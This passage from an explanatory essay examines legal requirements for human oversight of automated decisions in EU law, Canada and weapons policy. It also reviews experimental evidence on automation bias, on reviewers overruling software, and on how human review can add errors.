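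The last item suits a robot arm better than credit-scoring software. Stopping the arm keeps it from hurting anyone, but the effect of stopping the software depends on what the bank does with the waiting applications. If they go to loan officers, the software can't wrongly refuse anyone, though applicants may wait weeks for money they need now.

All five items are things the overseer must be able to do, and the provider has to enable them only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not require the overseer to open any particular file or spend a minimum amount of time on it. The overseer is on the loop because the refusal is sent unless they intervene.

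Baum and Laux argue that requiring a system to be "effectively overseen" may still protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, because the overseer must be prepared to intervene, whereas the wording of Article 22 requires only that a person took part. However, their argument compares supervision done well with human involvement done badly, and regulators already read Article 22 as requiring more than a person's presence.

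The item on automation bias is the least demanding of the five. It applies especially to systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions that people make. The provider has to enable overseers to remain *aware* of the bias, and a paragraph in the manual might be enough. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers follow a wrong score, and whether awareness makes them less likely to do so is an empirical question.

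### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. They are in the loop because the deployer can't act without their confirmation.

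The word "separately" matters because it affects how many false matches both checkers confirm. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second checker simply follows the first one's answer, the rate stays at one in ten. Even checkers who never talk to each other may be fooled by the same lookalike, so the real rate is probably somewhere in between. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both checkers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

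The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the second person's check where a mistake would do the most harm.

Police who search recorded footage also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, and this rule has no such exception. It is unclear whether having a person check the match satisfies the rule. A second officer who agrees that the faces match adds another opinion about the same picture, but a phone record that places the suspect in another city would be new evidence.

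### The deployer's duties and their delay

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's own duties. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and follow the provider's instructions. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If an overseer does nothing, individual refusals still take effect, but the bank must suspend use of the system and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

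The bank must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The woman who was refused a loan would therefore learn about the software even if a loan officer had decided her case, which Article 22 would not guarantee.

Article 26 does not specify how many overseers the bank needs. Deployers may organise their own staff to carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. Assigning two supervisors to 4,000 refusals a day would not clearly breach the article, unless the provider's instructions required more. The article also eases the monitoring duty for banks, which meet it by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

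None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that this amendment, which is separate from the pending proposal to change the GDPR, entered into force six days before the original date for the listed uses, 2 August 2026. Its preamble attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

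The delay will last longer for systems already in use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems placed on the market before the new date come under these requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private companies have no such deadline. A bank that installs scoring software in November 2027 and does not substantially modify it could use it for years without any duty of oversight under the AI Act. This gives the bank a reason to buy early and put off improvements.

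### Review that begins with a complaint

The right to human intervention in Article 22(3) of the GDPR already works this way. If the woman asks for a person to review her automated refusal, the reviewer should also consider anything she adds, according to the regulators' guidelines. The bank normally has one month to tell her what it has done, and can extend this by two months for complex requests.

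A person reviews the bank's refusal only afterwards, and only if the applicant asks. If the bank ignores her request, it breaks the law, but the refusal stands in the meantime. A correct answer a month later may be worth very little to an applicant who needed a car to start a new job the next week.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 applies the same idea to all but small online platforms. A platform may let software remove a post or suspend an account, but it has to give the user reasons and disclose whether it used automation. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up.

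A removed post stays down until the platform decides the complaint. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. "Supervision" suggests a person on the loop, who could oversee thousands of complaints at once, while "not solely" suggests that a person must contribute to each result. A platform whose software drafts every answer and whose staff check one in fifty would have a good argument that staff supervise the decisions, but a poor one that the decisions are not solely automated.

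Reviewing decisions on request costs much less than checking all of them, and it focuses on cases where somebody thinks there was a mistake. But it depends on people knowing they can complain and having the time and confidence to do it. If software wrongly refuses 100 people and 15 of them complain, even a perfect reviewer leaves 85 mistakes in place.

### Three human roles in the Platform Work Directive

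The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 uses all three approaches. It covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, whether or not they are legally employees.

| Duty | Where the person stands | If that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Oversee the effects of automated decisions, and evaluate them at least every two years | On the loop | Decisions such as who gets which ride take effect |
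| Have a human being take any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account | In the loop | The account stays open |
| Review a decision when a worker asks, and reply in writing within two weeks | Brought in afterwards | The decision stands, though the company has missed its deadline |

The directive's second duty covers "any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate" an account, so even a one-hour suspension needs a human decision. Uber's argument in the Dutch case that its suspensions were brief would therefore not help it under this duty. The drawback is that if a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, the company cannot block the driver unless someone is on duty.

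However, the directive sets no requirements for what this person must know or read. The people who carry out the first duty must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job, which is valuable protection when their overrides cost the company money. That provision does not extend the same requirements or protection to the employee who confirms suspensions. Courts may therefore have to consider again, as they did with Uber's team in Kraków, whether someone who clicked "suspend" really made the decision.

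Workers can get an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, so a company can't avoid the duty to explain by adding a person to the process. They can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the authority that role requires. If the company suspends them, it must give them written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect.

The deadlines can conflict. The company must reply within two weeks of a worker's request for review, but it must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of adopting it. If it suspends a driver on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, its reply is due by 24 March, but on a literal reading it should have reinstated her by 15 March if the suspension was unlawful. If it can't correct the decision, it owes her compensation.

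A survey of platform workers in Texas suggests why the directive does not rely on later review alone. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The data are self-reported and come from a place with different laws. But if a similar share of suspensions in Europe is mistaken, many drivers would lose income before a person reviewed their case.

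Most European drivers can't use these rights yet. A directive has to be written into national law, and until then a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company. Haász reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Stawiska reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026) that unions fear some countries will use the occasion to weaken their existing labour laws.

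The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late in putting a directive into national law. In 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers. Companies will face larger fines where the rules are in force. Data protection authorities enforce the duties on automated systems where data protection is involved, and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum.

### Canada's four impact levels

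In Canada, whether a person must take part in an automated decision depends on how much harm the decision could do. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department first completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the software, its data and the people it affects. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four impact levels.

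| Level | Score | Likely effects of a decision | Human part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | None required |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | None required |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

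At levels I and II, the software can issue a decision without any action by an official. At levels III and IV, an official is in the loop and must act before a decision is issued. These two levels also require human intervention at defined points earlier in the process. This partly solves the problem of the 950 job applicants whom software rejected before the recruiter saw anyone, though much depends on where a department puts those points. At every level, people must be told how they can challenge the decision.

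The scheme reserves officials' time for decisions that are hard to undo, but its boundaries are less firm than they look in the table. The questionnaire also awards points for safeguards such as consultation and data checks. If a department earns at least 80% of those points, it can deduct 15% from its impact score. A system that scores 55% would then fall below 50% and move from level III to level II, where a person doesn't have to make the final decision. Good safeguards may well justify the lower level, but the department answers the questions itself and has an interest in avoiding level III, which requires more staff.

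The level is also assigned to the system as a whole, though the people it affects may be in very different situations. Suppose a benefits office rates the impact of a two-week suspension of payments as moderate and short-term. That may be accurate for most claimants, but a claimant who is already behind on the rent could be evicted, and the system's level would not give that person a human decision-maker.

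### Weapons

The debate over whether supervision is enough is sharpest for weapons, the field in which the terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" became widely known. The current US directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" does not require a person to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service says this judgment means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

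A commander might launch a munition that circles over ten square kilometres for two hours and attacks any air-defence radar it detects. The commander has exercised judgment by choosing the area, the duration and the type of target, but if the munition has no link to an operator, humans are out of the loop for each attack. This use could satisfy the directive if officials consider that level of judgment appropriate to the weapon and the setting.

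The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks and do not target people. Having an operator on the loop therefore helps a weapon qualify for this exemption, even if missiles arrive too fast for the operator to judge each one.

Campaigners want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without such control and on all autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be legal but regulated. The rules could require that operators understand the system and can intervene, that the system is predictable and reliable,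 and that it operates only within limits on place, time and type of target.

Meaningful human control can therefore exist without a person in the loop for every shot. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles might be acceptable under this proposal, although it fires by default. The munition that hunts radars might be too, if its operator could call it off. Both standards give weight to limits that people set beforehand. The main differences are that the treaty would bind the states that joined it, would spell out what control requires, and would forbid machines from selecting people as targets, however carefully a commander had set the limits.

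The talks on such a treaty stalled on 21 November 2026, at a UN conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition, while the Guardian's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), emphasises Russia more.

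More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But all 128 parties to the convention have to agree, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others support. Human Rights Watch recommended moving the negotiations to a forum that decides by vote. That would probably produce a treaty sooner, but perhaps without the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

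The United States and China have been discussing the subject with each other. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The word "involved" describes both an officer who approves each strike and a commander who set a munition's limits the day before and can no longer recall it. Without a written text, neither government is committed to either reading.

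## How a machine's output changes what the reviewer decides

Most of these laws depend on a reviewer with the competence and authority to depart from the software's recommendation. Such a reviewer may still follow a wrong recommendation or overrule a right one. Only experiments and field studies can show how often either happens, and governments have rarely cited any when writing their rules.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

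Crootof and colleagues took their count of more than forty policies from Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend a human role when governments use algorithms to make decisions. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten were manuals, policies and court cases about American risk-assessment tools for criminal justice and child welfare. Green uses "human oversight" for any judgment a person makes about a particular output, so the term covers both a loan officer in the loop and a supervisor on the loop.

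The documents take three forms:

- **Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions**, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- **Fourteen stress human discretion.** They include Canada's directive and all ten documents on risk-assessment tools, whose developers and users point out that staff are free to override the score.
- **Seven ask for "meaningful" human input.** They suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

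Green argues that all three forms depend on an ability people have not been shown to have. Restrictions on solely automated decisions change little, because a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes government uses. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites studies in which they mostly did not. The three components of "meaningful" input do not solve the problem either. People often override algorithms for the worse, explanations can make them trust wrong recommendations more, and over-reliance persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. That last finding casts doubt on Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias.

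Reviewers are also likely to struggle because of how their job is set up. An agency buys software because it predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

Green's claim that policymakers rarely cite evidence that review works is easy to accept. The stronger claim, that people cannot review reliably, depends on studies that disagree more than Green's conclusion suggests. Green wants agencies to justify both the algorithm and the human role with evidence before they use either, which would lead to more studies.

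### Three ways for a reviewer to go wrong

A loan officer shows automation bias if she refuses a loan because the software recommends refusal, even though she has seen payslips that show a steady income. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for security flaws, distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias produces. The officer's refusal is an error of commission, because she followed incorrect advice. She would make an error of omission if the software failed to flag a forged payslip and she didn't look for one.

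In selective agreement, the officer accepts the software's advice when it fits what she already believes. If she distrusts self-employed applicants, she might accept a refusal without checking it but look hard for reasons to doubt an approval. She can also overrule correct output, for example by refusing a sound applicant because she has a bad feeling about him.

The same officer can do all three in one morning, and a remedy for one may make another worse. Warning her that the software makes mistakes might make her less likely to follow bad advice, but also more likely to reject good advice. Her overall rate of agreement can't show which problem she has.

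### Résumés, faces and fluent explanations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and served partly to disguise the purpose of the study. Each participant did this four times, once without advice and three times with recommendations from a simulated AI whose racial bias the researchers controlled.

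Without AI recommendations, participants selecting candidates for high-status jobs had a 49% chance of choosing mostly white candidates. That chance rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on that of real language models, it favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and participants favoured them 75% of the time. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor.

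In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, concluded that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". She also cited a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected no applicants without human review.

The experiment does not quite show automation bias, because nothing in the files contradicted the AI's recommendations. Participants had to choose three of four equally good candidates, so following the AI did not harm the imaginary employer. The effect on applicants is still serious. If recruiters break thousands of such ties in the same direction, they discriminate, though no single shortlist would reveal it. Even a conscientious reviewer would struggle to catch this kind of error when she sees one file at a time.

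Police work provides clearer cases of people trusting a machine too much. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was plainly wrong.

Language models may add to the problem because their advice comes with a fluent explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on how carefully these models treat claims about cause and effect, argues that such explanations make the output seem more credible. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people with fluent AI assistance felt that they understood a great deal but learned the least. That is worrying for reviewers, although people who learn less do not necessarily miss more errors. *Trusting the Tool* also tests whether a language model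 relies too heavily on another program's assurances, so replacing the reviewer with a second machine does not remove the problem.

### Professionals who often ignored the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reached a rather different result with people who make such decisions for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

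The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could repay money lent to them. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

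The professionals followed the two programs equally often, but not very often. When two applicants' overall grades were two steps apart, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, though the programs had an unusual advantage because the researchers had trained them on the same applicants' results.

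Weak advice still changed whom professionals chose. When they decided alone, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic program they discriminated against women instead. The generic program also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair program did not remove the bias over nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and say that professionals overrode the fair program in favour of the applicants they preferred. That sounds like the selective agreement other researchers have reported. But the study's figures also show that personal preferences affected choices about equally with either program or none. This suggests that the advice shifted people's choices towards its recommendations and left their prejudices much as they were. A person who reviews biased advice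 in this way adds their own bias to the program's, and the two cancel out only by chance.

The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. It recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which participants had asked for. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Reviewers who see their job this way are unlikely to protect applicants from a bias that suits their employer.

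Several differences could explain why the professionals resisted advice that Wilson's participants copied almost exactly. The professionals knew how each program treated gender and nationality, and their applicants differed in visible ways, such as education and income, that gave them a reason to disagree with the advice. Wilson's participants had matched résumés, a time limit and flat pay. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered most, but they show that people do not always follow a machine's advice.

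### When people correct the wrong things

In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich used short personal profiles to predict how well strangers had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had matched the two estimates to be almost identical, and told the students that the sources were equally accurate on average.

In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary for the Oxford Law Blogs, Sele and Chugunova report that students who had to accept the estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. When students could adjust it, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions. These effects of putting a person in the loop should interest any agency whose staff or clients distrust its software.

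The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate, although the loss was not statistically significant for predictions that began with the model's estimate. They adjusted the model's estimates less often than nearly identical human estimates, a sign of automation bias. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to change them by less when they did, so their review was a poor safeguard against large errors.

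One likely reason is that the students had no information beyond the profiles the model used. If a profile made a strong student look weak, it misled both the model and the student reading it, so the model's largest errors also looked the most convincing.

Judges who receive risk scores are an older example of people overruling the machine. From the 2010s, courts in several American states gave judges scores meant to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again if released before trial. The studies Green cites found that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people than the tools recommended. Researchers, including Albright in 2019, reported that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

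It is hard to prove that a particular override was a mistake, because the judge may know something the score leaves out, and nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A racial gap in how judges treat defendants with the same score is harder to justify. Judges' discretion was supposed to correct bias in the tools, but it let them add bias of their own.

A risk score can also change how a judge weighs the factors in a case. In experiments with simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public who saw a score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations. Green sees this as a difficulty for the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis*, which allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without the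 score. A score that never changes the sentence is useless, but if it sometimes does, the judge, like the recruiter in Colorado, may not know that it made the difference.

### What makes reviewers better or worse

Even a little extra effort can make reviewers less likely to correct a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. It is fairly common for a screen to let reviewers approve with one click but require a form and a supervisor's signature to override. Green mentions agencies that require written reasons and a supervisor's approval. Such a rule may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes disagreeing with the machine more work.

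Workload has a similar effect. In a 2010 review of decades of research on aviation, medicine and the military, Parasuraman and Manzey explained over-reliance as a problem of limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises their work as showing that people skip independent checks most often when they have a lot to keep in mind. The bank's supervisor, with 4,000 refusals to watch, is in that position. More time probably helps, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone four minutes, to match the pace of real screening, so their study doesn't show whether more time would have weakened the AI's influence.

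Incentives can lead reviewers to overrule the software or to follow it. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied consumer lending in Germany through a round table and interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the amount lent has a reason to overrule refusals, while one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts has a reason to be cautious. Officers who fear punishment for a bad loan may be less willing to depart from the software, since following it gives them an excuse.

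The officer also needs something to check the output against. How easy that checking is explains why studies of explanations appear to conflict. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, but according to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. An officer with the bank statements can easily check "Refused because of two missed payments in March", but not "Refused because of overall risk profile", which may only make the refusal sound considered.

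The best-supported remedy is to make people judge before they see the output. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, and both Green and *Trusting the Tool* cite experiments in which it reduced over-reliance or improved decisions. It would also give an employer in Colorado better evidence of independent review. But it is expensive, because the bank must pay an officer to decide every case and loses most of the time the software was meant to save. An officer who has committed to a wrong answer may also be reluctant to give it up, so reducing reliance on the machine may not reduce errors.

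Training against prejudice has had less certain results. In Wilson's experiment, people who took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening résumés were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the method needs further study before anyone relies on it.

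### Where human review helped

At the German lenders, software gives each application a green, yellow or red light. Staff generally approve the green ones and reject the red ones. Yellow means the software could not reach a clear recommendation. Those cases go to a risk analyst, who considers additional criteria and decides largely independently.

Staff can also bypass the software when a case doesn't fit its form. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the software treated him as having no income. In another case, parents on parental leave got a home loan because an employee understood their situation and processed the application by hand. Züger and colleagues propose "special case handling" as a separate role for humans in the loop, because these employees recognise that the software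 is assessing the wrong thing and handle the case without it.

These are lenders' own accounts of successes, and nobody counted the failures. The same interviews describe a business customer whom the credit department turned down because someone remembered an earlier default in the same line of business. Some staff also overestimated the software, calling it AI when it followed fairly simple rules that managers had set. Still, in the severance case, unlike in the ETH experiment, the adviser knew a relevant fact that the software lacked.

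*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared lists of candidates drawn up by recruiters, by AI and by both together. The recruiters' lists were fairer to women and men than the lists drawn up by AI alone, and became fairer when the recruiters deliberated more. Kaya works for Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company. The result concerns the balance of the lists, not whether the best candidates were on them, but it counts against any general claim that people only make biased software worse.

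Green also acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Child welfare staff there use a score that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Like the German advisers, these workers handle the cases themselves and can use information beyond the score.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

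Whether review reduces errors overall depends on three numbers: the machine's error rate (*e*), the share of its errors that reviewers catch (*c*), and the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn (*f*). The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a bank's software recommends 10,000 refusals and 5% of them are wrong, so 500 of the applicants would have repaid their loans and 9,500 would not. Loan officers catch 40% of the mistakes, which leaves 300, but they also overturn 3% of the correct refusals and so make 285 bad loans. Their review raises the total number of errors from 500 to 585, or from 5% to 5.85% of the decisions.

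These officers seem competent. They overturn 200 of the 500 wrong refusals and only 3% of the correct ones. But there are 19 correct refusals for every wrong one, so they add 285 mistakes while fixing 200. To reduce the total at that 3% rate, they would have to catch more than 285 of the 500 wrong refusals, or 57%.

The same officers would do far better with worse software:

| Software's error rate | Wrong refusals before review | Total errors after review (*c* = 40%, *f* = 3%) | Share of mistakes officers must catch to break even |
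|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 357 | Impossible |
| 5% | 500 | 585 | 57% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,440 | 12% |

In the top row, the officers make 297 bad loans, so they would add more errors than they removed even if they caught all 100 mistakes. As software improves, reviewers have to be much more restrained in overruling it, or they do harm. With *f* at 3%, even catching every mistake would not make up for the errors reviewers add once the software's error rate falls below about 2.9%.

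The formula gives all errors equal weight, although wrongful refusals harm applicants and bad loans mainly harm the bank. Review at the 5% rate cut the number of wrongly refused applicants from 500 to 300 but added 285 bad loans. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a bad loan would count 1,000 units of harm before review and 885 after it, and would therefore keep the officers. In criminal justice, the trade-off is between detaining people needlessly and releasing people who go on to offend.

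British and EU guidance treats routine agreement with a system's output as a warning sign, and in Colorado a decision against the output helps an employer to show independent judgment. A regulator could therefore take the 485 changes these officers make to 10,000 recommendations as good evidence that they think for themselves. Two clerks who confirmed everything would change none and leave the error rate at 5%. An employer could satisfy such tests for genuine review by overruling the software more often, and make more mistakes as a result.

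Reviewers can have a lot of influence even when they override few recommendations. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, showed on a standard machine-learning dataset that an overseer who may change only a limited number of recommendations can alter the overall results significantly. Suppose an employment office has 1,000 jobseekers and 100 training places, which its software divides equally between women and men. If caseworkers may change 5% of the recommendations, they could use those 50 changes to take places from 25 women and give them to 25 men, which would halve the number of women in training.

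It may be better to have officers review fewer cases, as the yellow light does. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of its 10,000 refusals as doubtful, and 300 of the 500 mistakes are among them. With the same skill as before, the officers correct 120 mistakes and make only 21 bad loans. Including the 200 mistakes that nobody reviews, the total falls to 401, or about 4%, for a tenth of the work. This gain depends on the software marking the refusals that are most likely to be wrong. If it marked 1,000 at random, the officers would correct 20 mistakes and add nearly 29. And the 200 applicants whose wrong refusals aren't marked as doubtful will never reach an officer unless they complain.

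## The people behind automated decisions, and the case against sorting decisions into human and machine

Software influences the people who review its output, as the experiments on hiring and lending showed. People also shape what the software decides, mostly before it handles its first case. Several legal scholars therefore argue that "human" and "automated" are poor categories for lawmakers, because hardly any decision belongs wholly to either.

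### The choices behind a refusal that nobody looked at

Suppose again that the bank's software refuses the woman her loan with humans out of the loop. Nobody saw her file, but someone at the bank or its supplier decided that the software should predict whether she would repay $8,000, not whether she could afford a smaller loan. Someone chose which past customers' records the software learned from, and left out their rent payments. Someone defined a bad loan as one more than 90 days overdue, so a borrower who paid on day 95 got the same label as one who never paid. A manager set the threshold at 620, with no exception for people who had just changed jobs. The woman scored 580, so the same software would have recommended the loan if the threshold had been 575.

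Such choices can express opinions about people as well as technical judgments. *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) cites the legal scholar Danielle Citron's example of a public benefits system in Colorado that required staff to enter whether an applicant was a "beggar". A person had decided to sort applicants that way, however automatic the later steps were.

Now suppose a loan officer decides the case. The software has still selected it for her by marking it yellow, placed it after 40 easier ones in her queue, and put the missed payments at the top of the summary on her screen.

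Put as an argument, the critique has four steps:

1. People choose the question, the data, the labels, the thresholds and the exceptions, so no decision is purely the machine's.
2. Software selects, orders and frames what people see, so few reviewed decisions are purely human.
3. Lawyers nonetheless label a decision by whether one person acts at one moment, usually the last.
4. The label therefore misdescribes both kinds of decision.

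Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. Step 3 is true of many laws, but Colorado's Act also covers earlier scores and rankings. Whether step 4 follows depends on what the label is for. "Refused by software" is a misleading account of how the bank turned the woman down, but it may be a correct answer if she asks whether anyone looked at her file.

### Who operates an elevator

Like most lawmakers, Crootof and colleagues count only someone involved in a particular decision as a human in the loop. They call their own definition "inherently misleading" because it hides everyone else who affects the outcome, including the people who design the system, select its training data, carry out its conclusions and evaluate it afterwards.

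They illustrate this with Jones's example of an elevator. If the task is to move the car up and down on request, there is no human in the loop, because buildings no longer employ elevator operators. If the task includes choosing a floor and deciding when to go there, the passenger is in the loop and does most of the thinking. Both descriptions involve the same machinery and people. A lawmaker who wanted "a human in the loop of elevator operating" would have to specify the task before anyone could tell whether a building complied.

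Jones analyses the elevator with an engineering scheme that divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. The passenger does the first three steps, and the elevator does the fourth. With a weather app, by contrast, software gathers and analyses the data, and a person then decides whether to walk or take the bus.

The elevator example makes the critique look more reassuring than it is, because the hidden human is the passenger, who is also the person affected and ends up on the floor they chose. In the loan refusal, the hidden humans work for the bank or its supplier, and the woman can't instruct any of them. The presence of people throughout a process doesn't show that any of them will act for the person it affects.

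Crootof and colleagues' list for a self-driving lorry is closer to her situation. It includes the engineers who set how confident the software must be before it acts, the insurers who judge the lorry safer than human drivers in some conditions, and the employer who orders all its drivers to use it. It also includes crash inspectors, city officials who plan the streets, and former drivers who form a union. A rule about the person in the cab doesn't directly affect any of these people.

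Crootof and colleagues argue that the narrow definition leads lawmakers to regulate an individual who can do only what the system and the employer allow, and to neglect the earlier steps that determine most people's results. They say it also lets lawmakers look active while avoiding more useful and more difficult rules. They accept that a narrow focus is sometimes useful, but object that lawmakers usually adopt it without noticing that they have made a choice.

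They trace part of its appeal to a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues published in 1951, which divided abilities into those that "men are better at" and those that "machines are better at". Machines' strengths included repetitive work and fast responses, while people's included improvising and exercising judgment. The list, known as MABA-MABA, makes it seem easy to fix a machine that lacks judgment by adding a person who has some. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", because a combination of person and machine has faults that neither has alone. For example, a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour is poorly prepared to exercise judgment when the car suddenly hands over control.

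### Laws that put a person in or took one out

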